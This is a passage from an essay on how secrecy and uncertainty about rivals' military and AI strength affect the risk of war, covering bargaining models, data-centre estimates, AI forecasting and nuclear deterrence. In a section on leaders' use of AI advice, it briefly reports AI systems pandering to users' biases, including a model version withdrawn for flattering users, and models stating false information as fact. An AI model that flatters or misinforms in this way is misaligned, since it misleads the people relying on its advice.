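Russia's build-up around Ukraine was soon a hard test of the argument. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had made it impossible for Russia to surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, and that the size of the force Russia would need without surprise might make Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the next month. In a later article for 360info, they replied that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, as security cameras do.

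One failure doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but Ukraine shows which facts satellites miss. The photographs showed how many Russian vehicles had gathered and where, but not whether Putin was bluffing or how hard Ukrainians would fight. Many observers thought Putin was bluffing, because Russian officials were using the visible threat of invasion to make demands of NATO.

### Secrets that governments choose to keep

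The ability to gather information may not reveal much if governments respond by hiding more. In his doctoral dissertation, Lindsey (2016) finds that states will often neither disclose information about themselves nor collect it about their opponents. Uncertainty would then still be linked to war, even with better means of spying.

Governments can even have reason to create uncertainty where there was none. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and decide how much to spend on arms before they bargain. In a large class of such models, each state gains by keeping the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

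If state B were sure that state A always armed heavily, B would concede a great deal, and A could secretly spend less on arms and still get the concessions. If B were sure that A never armed, it would concede little, and A could gain by arming in secret and fighting. A therefore does best by being hard to predict. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

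Governments create uncertainty about their strength for their own purposes, which is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Van Evera does, that they will disclose more. A government that discloses its strength puts itself at a military disadvantage, while its rival shares the benefit of avoiding a war. This is also a problem for the secret-alliance study, because deliberate uncertainty cannot be treated as if it affected some pairs of states and not others by chance.

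States have little choice but to keep some weapons secret, because those weapons stop working once the enemy understands them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast them with a new tank, which still works after an enemy has studied it. If the United States can disable North Korean missiles through a flaw in their electronics, North Korea can end that capability by finding and fixing the flaw. Announcing such a capability without explaining how it works would not help much, since the enemy would probably think the announcement was a bluff.

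In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this ability secret because it feared that the Soviet navy would make the submarines harder to find. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet navy did so, and American forces needed years to recover some of the lost ability.

In their longer study, Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that governments in a long peacetime competition are more likely to show a secret capability if they could replace it with another and if the enemy may struggle to counter it. The 2017 article gives an example of each choice:

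| Capability | Could the United States replace it? | How easily could the Soviet Union respond? | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY WING, an alleged programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command by electronic means | With difficulty | Fairly easily, by fixing the flaws | Conceal |
| Interception of Soviet air defence radio, 1983 | Yes | Slowly and at great expense | Reveal, to show that Soviet leaders had lied about shooting down a Korean airliner |

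A government can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the Pentagon let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were real and effective, but fed Soviet spies false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally. For example, a navy could prove that its missile can hit a ship at a given range but keep the guidance system secret.

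Secrecy can also mislead the government that keeps the secrets. Holmes warns that a weapon may disappoint if its crews have never been able to practise with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long describe American war games in which most players were not cleared to know about secret programmes. The organisers told them to assume the programmes would work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Leaders who plan a war on that basis may overrate their own strength, while their rivals underrate it because they know nothing about the weapon.

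### When better information makes things worse

Gaining accurate information does not always make a settlement easier. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows this with the same kind of single-offer game that Slantchev and Tarar used. The government making the offer starts out believing that its chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It then receives one piece of news, such as the result of a skirmish or a spy's report. The stronger the government really is, the more likely the news is to be good.

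If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, Fey's formulas give these results:

| News | Share the government demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 80% |
| Bad | 0.70 | 84% |
| Good | 0.92 | 67% |

After bad news, the government lowers its demand, but not by enough to offset the greater chance that its rival is strong, so war becomes more likely even though the government knows more than before. Good news is just as likely as bad, and averaged over both, the chance of war in this example falls from 80 to about 76 percent. Fey also finds cases in which a long series of reports will almost certainly raise the risk of war, though enough information must eventually remove it.

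The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises a 1999 study by the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord of seven crises between 1812 and 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord found that openness often made the crisis worse, although they could not tell whether it helped or hurt in 1914. Seven cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they weaken the assumption that having a lot of information about a rival will calm a dispute.

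Better information can also help an attacker. Iraq was buying satellite images from France when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*. A government that discovers how weak its neighbour is may demand more and, if the neighbour refuses, can choose where to strike. In the bargaining model, exposing a weakness should lead to a harsher settlement rather than war, because the weak side now knows it has to concede. That reasoning fails if the weakness is temporary, because the attacker then has a reason to strike before the weakness ends.

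Nuclear forces are an especially dangerous case. CSIS's *When Is More Actually Less?* calls for re-examining the risks of advanced surveillance between nuclear-armed states in a crisis. If one state could find all the other's missiles and submarines, it might be tempted to destroy them in a first strike, and the other might fire early to avoid losing them. The Soviet navy eventually hid many of its missile submarines in protected waters near home, which helped preserve a deterrent that the United States knew existed.

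### Which secrets are dangerous

The effect of hidden strength on the risk of war depends on how much it changes the odds of winning and on whether the rival suspects it. Suppose A has a secret weapon, and that without it A and B would each have an even chance of winning a war. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting.

| A's chance of winning with the weapon | B's belief that A has it | B's estimate of its own chance | The two estimates add up to | Is there a deal both prefer to war? |
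|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 50% | 110% | Yes |
| 80% | 0% | 50% | 130% | No |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 124% | No |
| 80% | 40% | 38% | 118% | Yes |

If the weapon adds only 10 points to A's chances, A can demand half the prize without revealing anything. B would rather concede that than fight, even without knowing why A is so firm. If the weapon adds 30 points and B does not suspect it, B will not concede enough to satisfy A. If B has some suspicion, a deal becomes possible again, though B may still risk war by making a low offer.

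Governments may be more cautious when they know how uncertain they are. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* argues that, on average, states act more prudently when the result of a war is harder to predict. A rival that knows it might be missing information is therefore less dangerous than one that is wrongly confident.

However, a rival may also overestimate hidden strength. The historian Ben-Ami Shillony, writing about the Pacific War, argues that secrecy can cause the war it was meant to prevent, because a country without clear information about its enemy assumes the worst and acts on it. A rival that only overestimates a hidden force will usually concede more than it needs to, but if it also thinks the force is growing, it has a motive for preventive war.

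Hiding a missile submarine's location does little harm, because the rival knows the submarine exists and can allow for it. Small secrets are also fairly safe, as are secrets between countries with no serious dispute. The danger is greatest when a secret would change who is likely to win, the rival does not suspect it, and revealing it would destroy the advantage. China's army in Korea met all three conditions, at least until its first attacks. It was large enough to reverse the course of the war, the Americans had missed most of it, and their aircraft could have bombed it on the march if China had revealed it.

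## How well governments can judge each other's AI strength

To judge how much AI adds to a rival's strength, a government has to estimate how much computing capacity the rival has, what its models can do, and how much difference they would make in a war. Outsiders can roughly measure computing capacity from space. A trained model, however, is a computer file, which is much easier to copy or hide than the large army China concealed in Korea in 1950 by camouflaging it during the day. Outsiders can test a model only if its developer lets them use it, and even the developer can't be sure what it would add in battle.

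### Measuring data centres from outside

The chips that train and run large AI models give off so much heat that they need rows of cooling equipment, much of it on the roof. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of this equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, owned by the chip company Huawei. They measured capacity in units of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

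| Question | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings hold AI chips? | Many cooling units on some roofs, few on other nearly identical buildings | 4 finished buildings |
| How much power can the computers draw? | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Which buildings are running? | Water vapour above a cooling tower, coloured blurs from turning fans | 3 of the 4 |
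| Which chips are inside? | Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months for installation | About 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs |
| How much computing can they do? | Huawei's figures for chip performance | As much as 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000) |

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The estimate for Horinger has a wide range, but even the top of it is only about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2, so there is little doubt about which is larger. Large sites also take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch expects the one building still under construction in August 2026 to be ready in early 2028.

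The capacity of a whole country is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing capacity equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total and eight times what is running at Horinger. Epoch combined evidence about chips that went missing outside China with evidence about dealers who sold them inside it. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that anyone detects, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The estimate leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

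Some unknowns would not change who is ahead. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of a crucial kind of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Governments have published little of what they know. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The sales estimates that Cottier and Bye used add up to about 1.5 million Huawei chips by March 2026. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, but they give very different impressions of Huawei's strength. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate, and argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing capacity without something like a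 rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

### Models and the methods behind them

Computing capacity is a poor guide to what a country's models can do, because some developers get much more out of it than others. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, published internal data on its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

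Outsiders had seen strong models and overestimated how much computing they took. A rival that works in the other direction, inferring the quality of a developer's models from its computers, will underrate a developer with unusually good methods. Suppose a government knows the size of a rival's training run to within a factor of two either way. If the rival's methods might be anything from equally efficient to four times as efficient, the run could be equivalent to one between half and eight times the size of the government's central estimate. This widens the range of uncertainty from fourfold to sixteenfold, and better satellites could reduce only the part that comes from the size of the run.

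A commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have needed more computing. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors but accepts that it cannot see their data, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Developers usually keep such figures secret from each other for commercial reasons.

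A government with access to a company's internal measurements could still misjudge the strength of its AI. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). But developers then train the model further by trial and error, which can greatly improve it without changing the loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 model scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the better loss. The companies also measure loss on different text, which makes comparing them even harder.

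A company's strongest models may be ones that nobody outside it has used. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the last of these scored well above the company's best public model. Readers in China learned about these models within a day, but only because Anthropic chose to reveal them.

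Governments may learn little about a rival's AI from a company's announcement, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026 Anthropic said this model was much better at hacking than earlier ones and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Most outsiders could not test a model of this class until June, when the company released one with added safeguards. A foreign government judging the model in April could reasonably have dismissed the announcement as marketing or treated the model as a serious threat.

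Inspectors with unusual access can still find the evidence ambiguous. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could have helped other developers, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A government that stole the same files would have the same difficulty interpreting them.

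### Tests, spies and former employees

Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so American officials can test them directly. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the best model it had tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed the best American one on almost every measure. Such tests establish only a minimum for what a country can do, because its companies may have stronger models they haven't released, and the results go out of date within months.

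Espionage can reveal more. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage writes that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their technology. Insiders can also steal it. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about its AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as when Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and joined the Chinese company Tencent.

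Each of these sources describes one company at one time. If algorithms are improving quickly, a file stolen last year may describe methods that the company has already replaced.

Developers could disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing capacity. These figures would help foreign governments as well as the public, but governments could infer little about military strength from them. A company or government hiding a lead would also have reason not to publish them.

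### From a better model to a stronger army

A country with the best model may not have the best AI-equipped army. Its armed forces first have to obtain the model, connect it to their own data and teach people to use it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, report that the American companies Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed in late 2024 to supply models for defence work through military contractors. A rival can read about these agreements, but it can't easily find out whether officers use the models well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection that includes Brundage's essay, add that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A satellite image of a data centre therefore doesn't show whether its work is civilian or military.

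France's experience in 1870 shows that the value of a new weapon can depend on training. The French army had an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, but had kept it so secret that few soldiers knew how to use it when the war began. Commanders often used it like a cannon, placing it at long range, where Prussian artillery could destroy it. The gun gave France a technical lead but made little difference to the war.

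The enemy will also adapt. Fearon, whose bargaining model began this line of research, argues in an essay for the same collection that even very advanced AI would not let a government safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect important computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs, and the attacker could never test the whole plan in realistic conditions. His argument is strongest for nuclear war, where a single mistake could be fatal. In a conventional war, AI might give a large advantage without working perfectly.

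Hacking tools are especially hard to assess because attack and defence draw on the same skill. A model that finds flaws in a rival's software can also find them in its owner's, and a country that repairs its own flaws first makes its rival's tools less useful. The organisations that received Mythos Preview were using it to make such repairs. The military value of a lead in hacking therefore depends on how good the model is and how quickly both countries fix their systems.

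Computing capacity still matters once a model exists. Brundage expects states that fall behind, or steal a model, to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running models. A rival's data centres therefore give some idea of how widely its army could use a model, though they show little about how capable its best model is.

A secret model, like any hidden weapon, is much less likely to block a deal if it barely changes the odds of winning than if it changes them a lot. Neither side currently has a reliable way to tell how much any secret model its rival may have would change those odds.

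### AI as a forecaster

AI might also help governments to make these estimates. In her essay for the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals is more destabilising than powerful AI itself. She imagines advanced systems that model how a crisis could unfold, for example by estimating the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a blockade would escalate. Governments and companies would build their own systems but could agree on common assumptions, tests and formats for the results. Even if their forecasts only partly agreed about what a military move would lead to, they could give diplomats a common starting point.

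Kreps wrote in 2025 that fully general AI was probably 15 to 30 years away, but that less general systems able to run large simulations might arrive sooner. Some governments are already trying AI forecasts. According to Erskine and Miller, the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested systems meant to predict enemy attacks. Intelligence agencies also use AI to collect and analyse information, so it indirectly influences decisions about war.

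A good AI forecaster could correct much of the overconfidence that Friedman found among officials. It could start with how often attackers with a similar advantage have won, and it would have no national pride or military career to bias its estimate. If false optimism comes mostly from bad reasoning, accurate forecasts that are easy to get should make it rarer.

AI systems would do less to correct false optimism that comes from secrets. If government A tells its system about a secret weapon and government B's system has no reason to suspect it, even two flawless systems will give different predictions about who would win. A good system would allow for unknown weapons, but it could badly misjudge how likely they were. Pooling data would require A to reveal the secret.

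A system's forecasts of war would be hard to check even if it had an excellent record. It could build that record by forecasting events whose outcomes are soon known, such as elections or ceasefires, and improve by learning from the results. A government in a crisis needs to know how a war would go, but if it settles without fighting, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Success with elections or ceasefires would therefore be encouraging but indirect evidence that the system could predict the outcome of a war with new weapons.

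Language models also sometimes hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Kreps describes these errors as rare and becoming rarer, but their harm depends partly on whether the model indicates when its answers are uncertain.

Suppose a military staff asks two AI models the same 100 questions about a rival's forces, and each answers 60 correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40 and declines the rest, so more than a quarter of its 84 answers are false. The second guesses wrongly on only two and declines the rest, so nearly all of its 62 answers are correct. The second is far safer to use, even though it gives no more correct answers than the first.

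Kreps accepts that such errors could build up over several steps of a decision and cause unintended escalation. She wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on what to do when one fails, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. She also concedes that rivals using the same system could make the same mistakes. Two governments that both wrongly expect a short war would agree with each other but underestimate what they stand to lose.

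### How leaders might use the advice

Erskine and Miller expect governments to rely increasingly on AI when deciding whether to go to war. Their main concern is automation bias, people's tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. They think this bias will get worse as models sound more human, because leaders may believe a system has weighed a recommendation carefully when it has only imitated someone who did. In their view, language models generate probable answers rather than seek the truth, and are right only when those answers happen to match reality.

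This overlooks that developers now also train the models by trial and error on increasingly hard problems, as Brundage explains. He thinks this could take them well past human ability wherever feedback is available. But the concern about deference applies even if the models are good, because a leader has more reason to stop checking a system that is usually right, and may then follow it when it is wrong.

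People do not always defer to computers, however. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, not officials deciding whether to start a war. If officials behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to trust it too much.

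Leaders may also use AI to confirm what they already believe. Brundage notes that AI systems readily pander to people's biases, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users. A leader who dislikes a forecast can also change the assumptions and run the model again until it produces a more favorable one. In principle, though, AI could give a dictator bad news that ministers would withhold for fear of losing their jobs.

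## Whether secret AI leads would make rival leaders overconfident

A secret AI lead is an advantage in militarily useful AI that its holder hides from rivals. Leaders have to judge what a rival's AI would do in a war, but outsiders can hardly tell what a model would add in battle, so a secret lead could give two governments very different ideas of how a war would go. The danger depends partly on which government is wrong and partly on whether they still fear nuclear retaliation.

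### Hopes of a quick victory

Attackers often think they have found a way to win quickly and easily. Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that they often rely on a new technology they believe they have before their enemy does. His examples include Germany's railways in 1914, American helicopters in Vietnam and American precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. He thinks AI could be especially tempting because it can speed up a war and help with attacks on command systems. A leader might believe that AI offers a quick way to eliminate the enemy's leadership.

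Like Van Evera, O'Hanlon mostly picks wars that went badly, so he cannot show how often a new technology made leaders confident without leading to war. Germany in 1914 is also a doubtful example, since Moltke expected a hard war. The technologies were not secret either, since France knew about Germany's railways and the Viet Cong knew about the Americans' helicopters. O'Hanlon's cases are therefore better evidence that leaders overrate their own new weapons than that hidden weapons mislead rivals.

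Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the main danger is a long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. During that period, governments will know that their rivals are making progress but not how much, or whether the results are meant for attack or defence. She compares it to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster race would be safer, provided that rivals could follow it through published test results and rough figures for computing.

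But none of those crises led to a war between the two superpowers, and governments that recognize their own uncertainty may be more careful. Racing faster might not end that uncertainty. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from an American think tank, warns that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment, so governments could race to get through the uncertain period without knowing when it had ended.

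### When AI raises the stakes of a disagreement

In the bargaining model, a disagreement about strength matters more when the disputed strength has a larger effect on the odds of winning. Suppose the two sides now disagree about whether government A has a large lead in military AI, and that A's chance of winning is 0.9 with the lead and 0.2 without it. As in the earlier case that ended in peace, A thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it has the lead, B thinks there is a 0.3 chance, and war costs each side 0.1.

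| | Earlier example | With the AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning if strong (pH) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A's chance of winning if weak (pL) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A's estimate of its own chance | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| B's estimate of its own chance | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| A's expected payoff from war | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B's expected payoff from war | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Sum of the two payoffs | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Left side of the condition, against total costs of 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
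| Result | a deal exists | no deal |

Neither government is surer than before about whether A is strong, and they disagree about it as much as they did, but A's strength now has more effect on who would win. Under the earlier odds, their beliefs had to differ by more than 40 percentage points to rule out a deal, whereas a difference of 29 points is now enough.

The margin in this example is tiny, and total costs of 0.22 would restore peace. The example also assumes that AI makes a very large difference in battle. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into military power at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes be unworkable. Fearon points out in his essay for the collection that even a brilliant drone swarm design needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. If AI changes the odds by only 20 points and total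 costs are 0.20, no disagreement about AI can rule out a deal.

### Real, imagined and suspected leads

A lead may be real or imagined, and a rival may miss it or overrate it. The table shows four cases. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.9 with a lead and 0.2 without one, except where both governments have a lead.

| Situation | A's true chance of winning | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum of payoffs from war | Is there a deal? |
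|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a lead that B does not see | 90% | 90% | 59% | 1.29 | No |
| A only imagines that it has a lead | 20% | 83% | 73% | 1.36 | No |
| Each has a lead that the other does not see | 50% | 70% | 70% | 1.20 | No |
| B suspects a large lead that A does not have | 20% | 20% | 24% | 0.24 | Yes |

If A has a real lead and knows it, A is not overconfident. B thinks the lead is only 30 percent likely, so it puts its own chance of winning at 59 percent when it is really 10 percent. This is false optimism only if B ignored good reports about A's AI. A vague rumour would not prevent a war, because a deal becomes possible only when B thinks the lead is at least 71 percent likely.

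When the lead is imaginary, A makes the mistake. In the table, A is 90 percent sure that it has a lead, but the evidence supports a probability of only 10 percent, and B judges that evidence correctly. War follows only because B does not share A's mistake. If B were also 90 percent sure that A had the lead, B would concede up to 0.93 of the territory and A would settle for 0.73, so they would avoid war without finding out that the lead did not exist.

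Leaders could easily believe they are ahead in AI when they are not. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND writes in another essay in the collection that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI could do, because this encourages investment. Secrecy can make this worse, as it can with other secret weapons, because a leader hears about the programme mainly from the people who run it.

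Real secret leads can make both governments overconfident at once only if each has one. Two countries cannot both be ahead in the same field, but one could lead in hacking and the other in guiding drones. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that very capable AI will arrive at different times in different fields. He finds this reassuring because neither country would gain an advantage in everything, but it also means that each could have a secret reason to expect victory.

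Suppose that a secret AI lead raises a government's chance of winning a war from 50 to 75 percent if its rival has none, and that two leads cancel out. Both governments have a lead, but each thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other has one. Each therefore puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, when it is really 50. If each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the disputed stakes by fighting, each expects war to be worth 60 percent of them, so no division can satisfy both. If only one in five governments has such a lead, both have reasoned correctly from what they know.

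According to Fey and Ramsay's argument, each government should then wonder why its rival is also willing to fight. If that raised each government's estimate of the chance that its rival has a hidden lead from 20 to 60 percent, each would value war at 0.50, and both would accept an equal split. But each may see its rival's willingness as a sign of resolve, as Debs suggests, and learn much less from it about a hidden lead. A government that thinks of AI as a race with one leader may also fail to consider that its rival could have a secret lead too.

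If B wrongly suspects that A has a large lead, B becomes pessimistic. It would let A have up to 86% of the territory rather than fight, while A would accept as little as 10%. With these numbers, B's mistake is more likely to make it give up land than to cause a war. But if B also expects the lead to grow, it has a reason to attack early.

### Fear of a rival's lead

Suppose B believes it has an even chance of winning today but that A's AI will cut that chance to 10 percent by the next period. With the same income and costs as in the earlier example of preventive war, attacking now is worth 4 to B. The best peace A can credibly offer is worth only 2.8, so B attacks. If B's chance would really fall only to 40 percent, A could offer a peace worth 5.5, and B would have no reason to fight. B attacks because it is too pessimistic about the future, rather than because it is optimistic about the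 war.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider this danger for the United States. They doubt that AI would give any country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the lasting ability to get its way in everything. But a rival that expected another country to gain one might still fear for its survival and attack first. It might also overestimate how much of a company's AI that company's government controls. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the abilities of private companies as an extension of American power.

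This fear justifies an attack only if a rival believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability of all three is 12.5 percent. If American assurances cut the last probability from 50 to 20 percent, the total falls to 5 percent.

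Patell and Guest give two reasons why such assurances may fail. An aggressive government could promise restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word, because the gains might be far larger than the damage to its reputation. Even a sincere government might be replaced, or change its mind once it had so much power. This is the familiar problem that a rising state cannot bind itself to future restraint, and the size of the expected change in power makes it worse.

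In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further, arguing that states would attack a rival that was close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. "Superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities," they write in a passage that Mazarr quotes. A state might secretly degrade the rival's training runs. According to Delaney's summary of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it might also launch cyberattacks on data centres or bomb the power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does, because no country would bid for sole control of superintelligence if it expected others to wreck the attempt.

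Mazarr doubts that this threat would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because superintelligence would probably emerge through many small steps. Neither government is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify a war. He fears that two countries committed to such attacks would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what they saw.

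Poor intelligence is a good reason not to attack, but it has not always stopped governments. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that it badly misjudged. Brundage expects a similar failure with AI. If a state believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces or build an unstoppable hacking tool, he writes, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming "even with incomplete information". The superpowers had years during the Cold War to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but Brundage thinks the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

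Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what it can do. He names preventive attack as the kind of conflict most relevant to the race for AGI, but he points out that a government afraid of falling behind must also decide that an attack would help. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company.

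A country could attack a rival's AI project without going to war. Mueller lists sabotage, hacking and assassination, which cost little and may be hard to trace. He adds that a country losing the race might accept retaliation in kind, since it would have less to lose. Such attacks are easier to imagine than an invasion, but they would probably do less damage to an AI industry spread over many sites, and one that went wrong could start a larger conflict. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, because rivals have less reason to attack a country that can absorb the damage.

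### Nuclear weapons and the cost of a mistake

In most of the examples so far, war costs the two sides a total of 0.20. Between nuclear powers, the expected cost could be much higher. Suppose a war carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear exchange, which would cost each side three times the value of the territory. That adds 0.30 to each side's expected cost and brings the total from 0.20 to 0.80.

A deal is now possible even if the two sides disagree completely about AI. If A is certain that it has the lead and B is certain that A doesn't, the left side of the condition for war is 0.7, which is less than 0.8. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would prefer any border that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 to war.

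This is why Fearon's claim that AI won't undo mutual nuclear vulnerability matters. Since an attacker can't be sure of destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade. Fearon cites North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but can use its nuclear forces to deter an invasion. He writes that before nuclear weapons, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match that the stronger side could win, while a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

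Better missile defences would not restore the old situation either. Fearon expects a threatened state to find other ways of delivering a bomb, such as by smuggling small devices into the enemy's country in advance or hiding them on the seabed. These measures would be dangerous, but they would leave an attacker open to serious harm.

A leader might still wrongly believe that AI had removed the nuclear danger. If A thinks AI could disable all of B's nuclear weapons before B used them, A's expected losses from war fall from 0.4 to 0.1. B doesn't know about this plan, so it still expects losses of 0.4. Their combined expected losses are now 0.5, low enough for complete disagreement about the lead to rule out a deal again. The mistake is dangerous because A overrates both its chance of winning and its protection from retaliation.

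Fearon thinks a planned first strike on these grounds is unlikely, partly because nobody could test the plan beforehand. Suppose a leader believes a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon, and that failure would do harm equal to ten times the value of the prize. The risk of failure alone would then cancel out half the value of the prize. The leader would have to be almost certain of success to find the strike attractive.

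Friedman's surveys showed that unjustified certainty is common among officials. They would presumably be more careful with a decision that could destroy their country, but a leader who trusts only a few advisers might hear little about what could go wrong. Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Horowitz (2026) argues that the more states trust their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. A state that fears a rival's AI might therefore hand more decisions to machines to make sure it could respond in time, which could create danger even if the rival's AI never becomes good enough for a first strike.

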